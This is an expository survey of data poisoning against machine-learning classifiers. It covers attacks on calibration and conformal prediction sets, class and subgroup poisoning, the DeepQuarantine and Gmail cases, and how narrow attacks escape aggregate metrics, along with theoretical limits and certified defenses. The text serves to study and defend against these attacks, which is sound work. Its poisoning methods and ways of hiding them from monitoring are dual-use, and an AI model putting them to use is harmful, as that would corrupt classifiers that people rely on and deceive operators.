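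A calibration test could also reveal doubt caused by an outsider's poison, if the test data is clean. After the attacker adds 16 false copies of the bank's message, the filter is only about 85% confident that the message is legitimate, although the message always is. But if the test data comes from the same poisoned mail, about 15% of the copies will also be labeled spam, and the filter will look calibrated.

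### Changing confidence through the input alone

Attackers can also use evasion to make a classifier unsure. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that lower, raise or randomise a classifier's confidence, or make its calibration as bad as possible, without changing its accuracy. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives a medical example in which someone alters a patient's data so that a system treats it as insufficient for a diagnosis.

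Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested ResNet-50, a standard network, on photographs and measured a calibration error of 3.7%. They then altered each colour value by at most 2/255 to lower the network's confidence without changing its answers, which raised the error to 25.2%. A variant that lowered the score of the true label raised it to 47.2%, probably because this can also make the network more confident when it is wrong. The researchers note that an operator who monitors calibration may take the model offline after such a jump, which gives attackers a way to deny service.

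These attacks end when the attacker stops altering inputs, but a poisoned classifier stays unsure until someone removes the poison and retrains it.

Altered inputs can also make a model wrong without making it unsure. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) put false comments on web pages and gave the pages to Jev 1.13, a model that chooses an action and reports its confidence without writing out its reasoning. When the comments contained a false answer, the model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence was still 83.4%. It was at least 80% confident on three-quarters of the tasks that it had got right before and now got wrong. A threshold of 80% would let those high-confidence errors through, so an operator can't conclude from a short review queue that the model is working. The researchers call the comments "poison", but they didn't change any training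 data.

### Poisoning a set of possible labels

Conformal prediction represents a classifier's uncertainty as a set of possible labels instead of one label with a confidence score. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*. The operator trains a classifier, runs it on separate calibration data and records the score it gives each example's true label. The operator then picks a threshold τ so that about 90% of these scores are at least τ. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores at least τ.

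A spam filter can therefore return "spam", "legitimate", both or neither. An operator who acts only on a single label has to send the message to the fallback if the filter returns both labels or neither. Researchers call the 90% "coverage", but "hit rate" is clearer because "coverage" can be mistaken for the share of cases decided without a fallback. The guarantee holds on average over all inputs if the calibration examples and the new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

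An attacker who can tamper with the calibration data can make the filter unsure without changing the classifier. With 99 calibration messages and a hit rate of 90%, τ is the tenth-lowest score. Suppose the attacker adds messages with labels so obviously wrong that they score almost zero. If he adds ten, τ becomes the eleventh-lowest of 109 scores, which is the lowest of the original scores. If he adds an eleventh, τ becomes one of his own scores, and almost every set will contain both labels. The filter is then useless, although he has poisoned only a tenth of the calibration data and none of the training data.

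*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who instead raises τ by altering a limited number of calibration examples. The sets then omit some true labels, and the hit rate falls below its target. The paper restores the guarantee by using more conservative sets, which may contain more labels. Contamination can also make a system abstain too rarely. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies a conformal test for inputs unlike the normal data. If some of the calibration data is abnormal, the test often flags too few such inputs. A system that uses the test to decide when to abstain would then give verdicts on some strange inputs it should have referred.

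Poisoning only the training data doesn't break the average guarantee, as Scholten and Günnemann explain, because the operator sets τ after training. If the classifier has become less accurate, the sets have to be larger. Suppose poison makes a two-label filter guess at random. Sets with one label are then right half the time, so 80% of the sets must contain both labels to reach a 90% hit rate (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). Most of the filter's mistakes have become abstentions. An attacker who knows the calibration data might still break the guarantee by making the classifier work better on that data than on new inputs.

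*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first poisoning attacks aimed specifically at conformal prediction sets. The attacker tries to change the classifier's uncertainty about particular examples instead of causing misclassifications. In the paper's experiments, these attacks changed uncertainty more effectively than ordinary poisoning did, and existing defences didn't work against them. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how an attacker can also enlarge the set for a single input by altering that input, without poisoning anything.

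Scholten and Günnemann limit the influence of poisoned data by splitting the training data into parts, training a classifier on each and using the classifiers' votes as scores. One poisoned training example can then change only one classifier. They also split the calibration data, produce a set of labels from each part and keep the labels that appear in enough of the sets.

Splitting only the calibration data worked well on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. With 1,000 calibration images in 22 parts, the sets contained 0.94 labels on average. For more than 87% of the sets, the researchers could prove that poisoning 15 of the images would not add a label. Protecting the training data was much harder. With 100 parts, the average set grew to 3.18 labels, so a system that acts only on single labels would often abstain even without an attack. With four poisoned training images, they could guarantee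 only about 34% of the sets against losing a label. The remaining sets might also keep their labels, but the method could not guarantee it.

*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) describes a more recent method, EnCP, that also splits the data and takes votes. The paper covers numerical predictions, for which conformal prediction gives a range instead of a set of labels. It finds that contamination can shift both the model and the threshold, and that these shifts need not disappear as the dataset grows, so more data from the same contaminated source may not solve the problem.

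## Systematic errors on one kind of input, and who gains from them

An attacker who makes a classifier unsure sends more cases to its fallback, where a person may notice that many of them look alike. Confident mistakes never reach the fallback. If the attacker can also limit these mistakes to one kind of input, most users will see no change in how well the classifier works.

### How an error stays in one place

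The toy filter from earlier scores every message with z = 1.5p − m − 0.5. An attacker who changes the weight for "meeting" affects everybody who writes about meetings. But suppose the operator adds a third feature, a, which is 1 if the header matches the mail of one small firm and 0 otherwise:

z = 1.5p − m + c·a − 0.5

If the firm's mail is unremarkable, training leaves c close to zero. The attacker then adds messages with the firm's header and ordinary wording, labeled "spam". The training algorithm can fit these messages with the least added error by raising c, because changing the other two weights would cause mistakes on everyone else's mail. If c rises to 4, the score of a message with two "meetings" and no "prizes" goes from 0.08 to 0.82 if it comes from the firm, but stays at 0.08 if it comes from any other sender.

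A filter that only counted "prize" and "meeting" could not single out the firm. Neural networks can learn distinguishing features on their own, so an attacker may be able to isolate a group that the operator never thought of as one.

### Poisoning a whole class

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, designed two attacks on image classifiers. One makes the network give the same answer to nearly everything, and the other makes it fail on a single "victim" class. In both, the network's owner updates a trained network on new data. The attacker knows the network's weights before the update and chooses the labels of his own examples.

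Suppose he wants the network to answer "deer" to everything. He could take a picture of a frog and label it "deer", but this does little. Zhao and Lao's explanation is that an ordinary frog picture also contains some features that the network associates with other animals. They therefore make the frog more froglike before changing its label:

poisoned picture = x − ε·sign(∇(λ·f_deer(x) − f_frog(x)))

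Here f_deer and f_frog are the network's raw scores for the two classes, and λ sets the weight of the deer score. Each colour value moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the deer score and raises the frog score. To learn to classify this picture as a deer, the network has to extend its "deer" region far into the region it classifies as "frog".

In one test, a single picture of this kind raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 20% to about 70%. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, another reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 6.7%. But the network trained only on that picture during these updates, which no operator would do. When Zhao and Lao mixed poisoned and clean pictures in a training set of 1,000, the error rate still rose above 50% at the higher poisoning rates, so the attack was broad enough to count as availability poisoning.

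The attack on a victim class is model skewing. It is harder because poison from one class tends to disrupt how the model classifies the others. Zhao and Lao's attacker takes an equal number of pictures from every class. He treats the victim class's pictures the same way as the frog, then gives them a wrong label. He also exaggerates the features of the other pictures but leaves their labels correct, which helps the model keep classifying those classes correctly.

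They tested this on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the victim class and "airplane" as the false label, and poisoned half of the training pictures. The table compares the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under their method and under plain label flipping. The last column averages their results for the ten classes.

| Attack | Trucks | Worst-hit other class | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of all poisoned pictures | 18.4 | 32.7 | 14.9 |
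| Flip the labels of poisoned trucks only | 8.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Zhao and Lao's method | 51.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Most of the pictures counted in the 50% poisoning rate had correct labels. If the attacker divided 500 pictures evenly among ten classes, only 50 of them were trucks labelled as airplanes, though he would still have to supply the other 450.

An operator would probably notice a fall of 5.5 points in overall accuracy. Nearly all of it comes from trucks, which make up a tenth of the pictures. On ImageNet, adding 100 poisoned pictures to 1,000 clean ones reduced accuracy on the victim class by 62 points. If accuracy on the other 999 classes had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.06 points. But Zhao and Lao found the other classes harder to control on ImageNet, perhaps because the features of one class are harder to separate from the rest when there are so many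 classes.

### Poisoning a subgroup

Attackers may want to cause errors on a group narrower than a class, such as one firm's legitimate mail. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied this case in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). According to *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later paper on the same kind of attack, the target is a distribution instead of a list of known examples. The attacker therefore has to cause errors on messages not yet written.

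Jagielski and colleagues define the subgroup by a function F(x), which is 1 for inputs in the subgroup and 0 for all others. They then measure two things on new test data:

target damage T = rise in the error rate where F(x) = 1

collateral damage C = rise in the error rate where F(x) = 0

The attacker wants a large T and a small C. If the subgroup makes up a share π of all inputs, overall accuracy falls by

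πT + (1 − π)C

The attacker can pick the subgroup by known attributes, such as age or education. Or he can train a network on similar data of his own and cluster the examples by the numbers it calculates in its last layers. The resulting groups may have no obvious description, but they are easier to attack. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, clusters based on the last layer lost an average of 32.7 percentage points of accuracy in the five worst cases, compared with 18.7 for clusters based on the raw pictures.

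The attacker takes examples of the subgroup from his own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training set. He doesn't need to see the victim's data or weights, although in most of the experiments he knew what type of network the victim used.

Jagielski and colleagues measure the amount of poison relative to the size of the subgroup. A ratio of 1 means one poisoned example for every genuine member, and the poisoned examples may then make up less than 1% of all the training data. The table gives the average rise in error rate, in percentage points, for the five worst-hit clusters. The researchers retrained every layer of the larger networks, but only the last part of the smaller ones for faces and film reviews.

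| Task | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures, small network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, large network | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Gender from faces, small | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| Gender from faces, large | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews, small | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Film reviews, large | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Income from census data | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

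The larger networks were more accurate without poison, but poisoning harmed them more, possibly because they learn more detailed boundaries around individual subgroups. The worst case used 126 mislabelled pictures, 0.5% of the training set, and raised the error rate on one CIFAR-10 cluster by 74 percentage points.

These are the worst results out of as many as 100 clusters, and the researchers identified them from the test data after the attack. Many clusters had few test examples, so some of the highest figures may partly reflect chance. An attacker with a particular victim in mind can't choose the most vulnerable cluster and has to work with whatever mail the victim has. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability still varied widely between subgroups of the census data under attacks stronger than label flipping.

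The damage was also less confined to the target than it looks. For the large CIFAR-10 network at a ratio of 1, collateral damage averaged 1.3 points. The five worst-hit clusters each made up about 0.7% of the data, so by the formula above, damage to one such cluster accounts for roughly 0.4 points of lost accuracy and damage elsewhere for 1.3. About three-quarters of the loss therefore fell outside the target, although some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs. When the attacker formed the clusters with a different type of network from the victim's, average damage in the five worst fell from 61.6 points to 15.7.

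Selecting people by their attributes usually did less damage than clustering, but the results are easier to interpret. With two false examples for each genuine one, accuracy in predicting the incomes of Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. For one age group of Latino and Middle Eastern people, accuracy in recognising gender from faces fell from 100% to 60%. This fall was exactly 40 points at every ratio tested, which suggests that the test set contained very few such faces. The face classifier was given only pixels, not anyone's age or race, so it must have learned to tell these groups apart from the images alone.

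An attacker can do more damage than label flipping alone by also altering the pictures. On the small face network, at a ratio of 1, flipping alone caused an average of 8.4 points of damage in a sample of ten clusters. Using the gradient to alter the pictures raised the average to 15.5 points and took 40 seconds. Influence functions, a slower way to estimate how each training example affects the classifier's errors, raised it to 38.6 points but took 5.4 hours. On the large network, the gradient method did less damage than flipping alone, and influence functions were too slow to finish.

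Subgroups can also help attackers who want to target particular inputs. Jagielski and colleagues ran an existing clean-label attack against sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images, with 500 poisoned examples each time. The attack caused mistakes on 13.4% of the targets when they came from one cluster, but only 7.2% when they came from anywhere in a class.

The researchers also prove that some classifiers have no automatic defence. Suppose n training examples fall into k separate subgroups, and the classifier labels each subgroup using only that subgroup's examples. The smallest subgroup has at most n/k members. An attacker can match each of them with a false example, and the algorithm then cannot distinguish the genuine half from the false half. The proof doesn't apply to classifiers that apply what they learn from one subgroup to another, or to operators who have people check the data. In the experiments,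 no subgroup fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as many false examples as genuine ones, so real networks only partly match the proof's assumptions.

### Getting bad inputs accepted

Spammers have the clearest motive for skewing a classifier. Bursztein describes at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He doesn't say that any succeeded. The attempts are good evidence that criminals think poisoning is worth trying, but they don't show how well it works against a large operator.

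A malware author has a similar motive, since a scanner that has learned to accept his program no longer protects its users from it. Antivirus companies share many of their samples and verdicts through VirusTotal, a service where anyone can submit files. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a case that McAfee researchers found there. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. Some of the variants could not run, but they still received the ransomware family's label.

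AVID classifies the case as poisoning, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also lists it. The uploader's goal is unclear. Training on the broken files could make a classifier worse at recognizing the real ransomware, or cause it to flag harmless files that resemble them. He may also have just been trying out the tool. Wrong labels on a shared platform make poisoning possible, but they don't prove that anyone's classifier got worse.

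### Getting a rival's inputs rejected

In *Trust Under Siege* (2025), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues deliberately exploited the same kind of weakness to get good files rejected. They added tiny patterns typical of malware to harmless Android apps, which was enough to make antivirus programs label the apps malicious. Classifiers trained on those labels learned from mislabeled examples, even though the attacker never edited a label.

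Bursztein found a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He also lists covering their tracks as one reason attackers weaponise feedback. In June 2026, researchers reported that classifiers that screen prompts for language models can also be made to flag harmless prompts.

Kaspersky's researchers describe on Securelist how they tested this kind of attack on their own product, DeepQuarantine, a neural network that picks out suspicious emails and holds them temporarily. During the hold, Kaspersky's analysts and automatic systems write new rules for detecting spam. The system then scans each held message again and delivers it if no rule matches. The network classifies messages using the order of the technical headers, the name of the sender's mail program, and the Message-Id, a code that the mail program gives to each message. It does not use the text of the message.

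The training data comes from Kaspersky customers who have agreed to share data. The company collects the headers of their mail together with the verdicts of its main spam filter, which it uses as labels. An attacker can therefore get examples into the training set by sending mail to these customers.

In the researchers' scenario, the attacker wants all mail from his employer's rival to end up in quarantine. He finds out what the rival's headers look like and sends the customers spam with similar ones. He fills the body with blatant advertising or known phishing links, so that the main filter is almost certain to block it. The network then trains on headers that look like the rival's and are labeled "spam".

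The researchers made up the headers, without sending any of this mail, and added them in the same proportion to clean training and test data. Each false header copied the rival's mail program and header order. Its Message-Id contained the rival's domain and a random identifier of the right length. Securelist gives the poisoning rates as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%" but later discusses results for 1% and 5%, so the list was probably meant to read 0.1, 1, 5 and 10%.

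Precision and recall hardly changed at any of these rates, so the poisoned model could have passed its tests. But when the researchers gave it headers from the rival's real emails, it strongly tended to quarantine them once the poison exceeded 5% of the data. To see which parts of the headers mattered, the researchers hid one part at a time and measured how the model's confidence changed. The model relied mainly on the Message-Id when there was too little poison to cause false alarms, and about equally on the Message-Id, the mail program and the header order when there was enough.

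The researchers point out that to supply 5% of the training data for a model that trains on 100 million emails, an attacker has to send more than five million, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. When they instead built a backdoor around a timestamp matching the model's release date, 0.1% was enough.

The researchers conclude that the attack could cut off the rival's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers. But by their own description, quarantine delays a message and blocks it only if a new rule matches on the second scan, so the rival's mail might just arrive late. The rival could still lose a contract with a deadline, and an analyst who saw millions of spam messages with the same headers might well write a rule that blocked the rival's real mail.

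### Making the victim switch the classifier off

An attacker who wants people to stop using a classifier has no reason to hide the errors it makes. A dictionary attack that sends a third of people's legitimate mail to the spam folder succeeds when they notice and turn off the filter. All spam then gets through, including spam from people who had nothing to do with the attack.

Tay, a chatbot rather than a classifier, is the best-known system that its owner withdrew after hostile users corrupted what it learned. MITRE ATLAS (2020) includes the case. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and it learned from its conversations. Users of 4chan fed it racist and abusive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command, and Tay began to use such language with other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch and apologised.

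Tay is only a loose parallel. Microsoft could do without a chatbot that insulted people in public, but a mail provider can hardly do without a spam filter and would more likely go back to an older version. The attacker may only be able to get the filter weakened, not removed. For example, an operator who receives complaints about blocked mail might raise the threshold for marking messages as spam, which would let more spam through.

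### Why the operator may not notice

An attacker who wants his own mail accepted or a rival's rejected usually needs the operator to keep using the poisoned classifier. The argument that the operator will do so has four premises, some of which are better supported than others.

The first is that outsiders supply some of the training data, as they did for Gmail and DeepQuarantine. This may not be true of a company that trains only on its own records, and most practitioners in the survey described earlier said outsiders had no access to their training data.

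Next, the test data has to contain the same poison as the training data. This happens easily when an operator collects examples from live traffic and sets some aside for testing. Suppose an operator tests a filter on 100,000 messages, of which 20,000 are spam. The filter catches 18,000 of the spam messages and wrongly blocks 200 legitimate ones. An attacker then adds 5,000 spam messages that imitate the headers of a firm with 50 real messages in the test data, and the retrained filter blocks everything with those headers.

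| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| After the attack, poisoned test data | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| After the attack, clean test data | 98.6% | 90.0% |

On the poisoned test data, the filter seems to have improved, although it now blocks all the firm's mail. As with the dictionary attack, checking the labels would not help. Of the 5,050 messages with these headers, 5,000 are spam, so for a filter that uses only headers, classifying them all as spam is the most accurate choice on this data. The problem is the proportions, since the data contains far more imitations of the firm's mail than real messages from it.

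Clean test data would show a fall in precision, but only a slight one, because of the third premise: the slice is small. Suppose that a firm accounts for 0.1% of all traffic, and that poisoning raises the error rate on its mail from 1% to 90% without affecting anyone else's. Overall accuracy then falls by

0.001 × (90 − 1) = 0.089 percentage points

If accuracy was 99% before the attack, it is now 98.91%. A test on 10,000 messages would include about ten from the firm. At this level of accuracy, chance alone typically shifts the result of such a test by about 0.1 points, so a fall of 0.089 points could not be distinguished from chance. In a test on a million messages, chance typically shifts the result by only about 0.01 points, so the same fall would be easy to detect.

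This calculation assumes that the attack adds no errors on other inputs. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, attacks often raised the error rate on those inputs by more than a percentage point. An increase that large would lower overall accuracy more than ten times as much as losing the firm's mail. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to avoid side effects as well as choose a small target.

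The last premise is that retraining normally changes a classifier's results even without an attack. Even if accuracy falls by 0.089 points on a large test, the operator may attribute this to a change in the mail. Kaspersky's researchers ran into this problem when they used standard statistical tests to compare old and new versions of DeepQuarantine. On large samples, they found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. On small samples, they often found none, because the sample might not include any of the targeted messages. To detect most of the attacks, they had to develop their own test based on the Wasserstein distance.

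Together, the four premises make a good case that an operator who looks only at aggregate metrics can miss a narrow attack, but someone may still notice it. The firm may complain when its customers stop replying, although it might first blame its own mail server. The operator may also notice the poisoned messages as they arrive. In the DeepQuarantine experiment, the sheer volume of five million similar messages would probably have exposed the attack, even though the metrics would not have.

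### Broad attacks and standard metrics

According to NIST's terminology report, availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics. Zhao and Lao also expect regular accuracy checks to work against it, because its purpose is to reduce accuracy. But Securelist concludes that standard quality metrics do not reveal data poisoning.

These claims conflict only if they refer to the same attacks. NIST means attacks that degrade the whole model. Kaspersky's researchers tested attacks on one company's mail, and their conclusion is too general if it covers every kind of poisoning. The formula πT + (1 − π)C shows why the two kinds of attack affect total accuracy differently. If a firm's mail makes up 0.1% of inputs (π = 0.001), a filter that blocks all of it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of total accuracy. If the attack hits most inputs, π is close to 1 and nearly all the damage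 appears in total accuracy.

Poisoned test data also hides a broad attack less well than one aimed at a single kind of input. With about 1% of the training data poisoned, the larger Usenet word list made SpamBayes misclassify over a third of legitimate mail. Even if the attacker had also supplied 1% of the test messages, the rest would have included plenty of correctly labeled legitimate mail, and the filter's mistakes on it would have been obvious. To hide damage on that scale, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of the test labels.

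Zhao and Lao recommend accuracy checks for both their attacks, but these checks would not reliably catch their victim-class attack. A check would reveal the 5.5-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not the 0.06-point drop on ImageNet. Accuracy checks also miss some broad attacks, such as those that make a classifier abstain more often while its most likely answers stay correct.

### Gaining without knowing

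People can benefit from a skewed classifier without knowing that someone poisoned it, so an operator who discovers the attack can't assume that whoever benefits is responsible. In the DeepQuarantine scenario, the attacker works for a competitor of the targeted firm, and his employer may not know what he has done. Other companies in the same market could also win customers from the firm. If someone fakes feedback to get a loan, as in OWASP's example, other applicants with similar records become more likely to get one too.

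An attacker can also make an innocent person look guilty. Bursztein says that Google has seen "countless cases" in which attackers artificially promoted legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get its owner penalised. Hundreds of fake likes on a photograph don't prove that the photographer bought them. If a company punished every beneficiary, attackers could harm a competitor by poisoning a classifier in the competitor's favour and waiting for someone to find out.

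The source of the data is better evidence than who benefits, but it can also mislead. Securelist notes that an attacker can send poisoned emails through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, so that they don't all come from the same addresses. The computers' owners probably don't know that their machines sent anything.

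## How far an attacker with limited data can move a classifier

The attacks described so far needed very different amounts of poison. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, needed to control about 1% of the training data, while the attack on DeepQuarantine needed more than 5%. These figures are for particular attacks, and a better attack might need less. To find the most damage a given amount of poison could do, researchers have to reason about all possible attacks at once.

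### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that asks for training examples one at a time. Each time, there is a fixed chance that an adversary supplies the example, with any content and any label he likes. He has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of honest examples and everything the learner has worked out so far. The learner has to produce, with high probability, a classifier whose error rate is below a target ε, whatever the correct rule and the distribution turn out to be. No learner can guarantee this once the poisoning rate reaches

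ε/(1 + ε)

As *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* puts the result, it applies to every nontrivial learning problem and to any amount of training data.

The proof compares two scenarios that the learner cannot distinguish. If ε = 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or 4.76%. For example, a filter might train on 21,000 messages, with 1,000 (4.76%) from an attacker. Of the 20,000 honest messages, 5% come from one firm, and the other 95% don't help the filter classify that firm's messages.

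| | World A: the firm is respectable | World B: the firm sends spam |
|---|---|---|
| Honest examples of the firm's mail | 1,000 labelled legitimate | 1,000 labelled spam |
| Attacker's copies of the firm's mail | 1,000 labelled spam | 1,000 labelled legitimate |
| What the filter receives | 1,000 with each label | 1,000 with each label |

The filter gets the same training data in both worlds, so it has to treat the firm's mail the same way in both. If it gives all of that mail one label, it will be wrong about all of it in one of the worlds, an error on 5% of the mail it classifies. If it labels the firm's mail at random, it will still be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Doubling the number of messages wouldn't help, because the labels would still be evenly split, with 2,000 of each.

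The attacker needs one false example for every honest example of the firm's mail. If the attacker's share of the data is η, honest examples make up 1 − η, and a fraction ε of those are the firm's mail. The attacker therefore needs η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε). Jagielski and colleagues used the same one-to-one matching in their proof about subgroups.

The formula can also be solved for the error rate. On suitable data, an attacker who controls a share η of the training examples can prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error rate below η/(1 − η), the ratio of poisoned to honest examples. This limit is about 1% when the attacker controls 1% of the examples, and 11% when they control 10%.

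Just below the limit, a guarantee may be possible but require a great deal of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning* proves that the learner needs at least on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, where Δ is the gap between the poisoning rate and the limit, and d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. With ε = 5%, raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 4.7% multiplies the first term by about 150 and the second by about 12.

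In Kearns and Li's main model, the adversary can replace only randomly selected examples. In the "nasty noise" model, a stronger adversary sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to corrupt. Learning is then at least as hard as in Kearns and Li's model at the same poisoning rate, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out. Random mistakes are much less harmful. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird in which efficient learners coped with many randomly flipped labels.

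The limit describes the best possible learner on the worst possible data, so it doesn't predict how a real classifier will perform. A particular training method may do far worse. Bouaziz and colleagues, for instance, made a network's training collapse with 1% poison, although their attacker could make new images for every batch. But real data may also be less vulnerable than the example. If the respectable firm's messages resembled other legitimate mail, that resemblance would give the filter some evidence against the false labels.

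### The worst damage after removing outliers

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates a limit on the damage an attacker can do for a given dataset and defence. The defender deletes all training examples outside a permitted region and trains a classifier, such as an SVM, on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds k poisoned examples for every clean one.

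For any set of weights w, the defender can calculate

U(w) = average loss on clean data + k × highest loss of any permitted example

U(w) is the highest total loss the attacker could cause if the weights stayed at w. Training minimizes the total loss, so the total after training can't exceed U(w). The loss on the clean data can't exceed U(w) either, because no poisoned example has a negative loss. Every choice of w therefore gives an upper bound, and the defender looks for the lowest one.

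Suppose a set of weights has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data. If the worst permitted example has a loss of 2, three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones give a ceiling on the loss of 0.03 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.09. If the attacker can place an example with a loss of 20, the ceiling is 0.63. The SVM's loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a ceiling of 0.09 means an error rate of at most 9%.

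Steinhardt and colleagues search for the lowest ceiling by repeatedly finding the permitted example with the highest loss under the current weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The examples they find also form an attack. If this attack causes a total loss close to the ceiling, the defender knows that the ceiling is at most slightly above the highest loss an attacker could cause.

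The ceiling is approximate because it relies on the classifier doing about as well on new inputs as on clean training data, and on the defence deleting little useful clean data. It also requires a convex training problem, which excludes neural networks. The calculation needs the clean data, so an operator can't run it on a training set that may already contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for testing defences at the design stage. According to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), it is an open question whether improving the attack could also tighten the ceiling.

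One defence tested combines two rules. The first deletes examples too far from the average of their class. The second does the same but measures distance only along the line through the two classes' averages. In the first experiments, the defender knew the true averages, which no real operator does.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Features | Poisoned per 100 clean | Error rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
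| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 30 | At most 4% (ceiling 7%) |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30 | At most 4% (ceiling 10%) |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3 | 23%, up from 12% |

With 30 poisoned examples per hundred clean ones, Kearns and Li's formula gives an error rate of 30% on the worst possible data. Error on the two image datasets stayed far below that because their classes are well separated and the defender had reliable information from outside the poisoned data. The same defence hardly restricted the attacker on the reviews. Most of the 89,527 words are little help in telling whether a reviewer liked the film, so they don't move the two classes further apart, but they give the attacker many ways to build a harmful review that still passes both rules.

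The image datasets were much less safe when the defender had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets with up to five poisoned examples per hundred clean ones. With 30 per hundred, the error rate rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. The poisoned examples had moved the estimated averages, which rotated the line between them and let the attacker place examples far outside the original permitted region.

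### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tried to explain these differences. A linear classifier gives every input a score, like the z of the toy filter, and they measured three things on that scale. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores. The standard deviation is how much the scores vary within a class. The permitted range is the distance between the highest and lowest scores a poisoned example could have. A classifier should be hard to poison if the separation is large compared with the other two.

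They ran four leading attacks on seven datasets with no defence in place, adding three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. The table gives the results of the best attack on a linear SVM.

| Dataset | Error before | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ standard deviation | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
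| Income from census data (Adult) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron email, borderline messages removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The spam filter trained on Enron email was by far the easiest to poison, and its accuracy on clean mail did not reveal this. After the researchers removed the 3% of messages nearest the decision boundary, the filter made almost no mistakes on clean mail but was just as vulnerable. The census classifier was wrong about more than a fifth of people before the attack, and poisoning made it only slightly worse.

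However, the census figures slightly overstate the support for the theory. Suya and colleagues calculated both ratios using only inputs that the clean classifier got right, and excluding its many mistakes makes the two classes look further apart. They count an attack as effective if it raises the error rate by more than the share of poison. By that test, the attack on the census data narrowly succeeded, although they describe the dataset as robust.

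To see why separation matters, consider inputs with a single feature, whose values in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best boundary lies halfway between the classes' averages. If the averages are D apart and poison moves the boundary by s, the error rate becomes

½Φ((2s − D)/2σ) + ½Φ((−2s − D)/2σ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The next table shows the effect of moving the boundary by one standard deviation (s = σ).

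| Distance between averages | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 15.9% | 26.1% |
| 4σ | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| 6σ | 0.1% | 1.1% |

When the classes are far apart, few inputs lie near the boundary, so shifting it by the same amount causes fewer mistakes. For this simple case, with classes of equal size, Suya and colleagues prove that no attack does better than putting all the poison, with the wrong labels, at the two ends of the permitted range. A wider range gives these examples a higher loss and therefore more influence. If the range is wide enough, the attacker can reverse the classifier, so that it gets most inputs wrong. A reversal is harder to achieve when the classes are far apart, but it does more damage if it succeeds.

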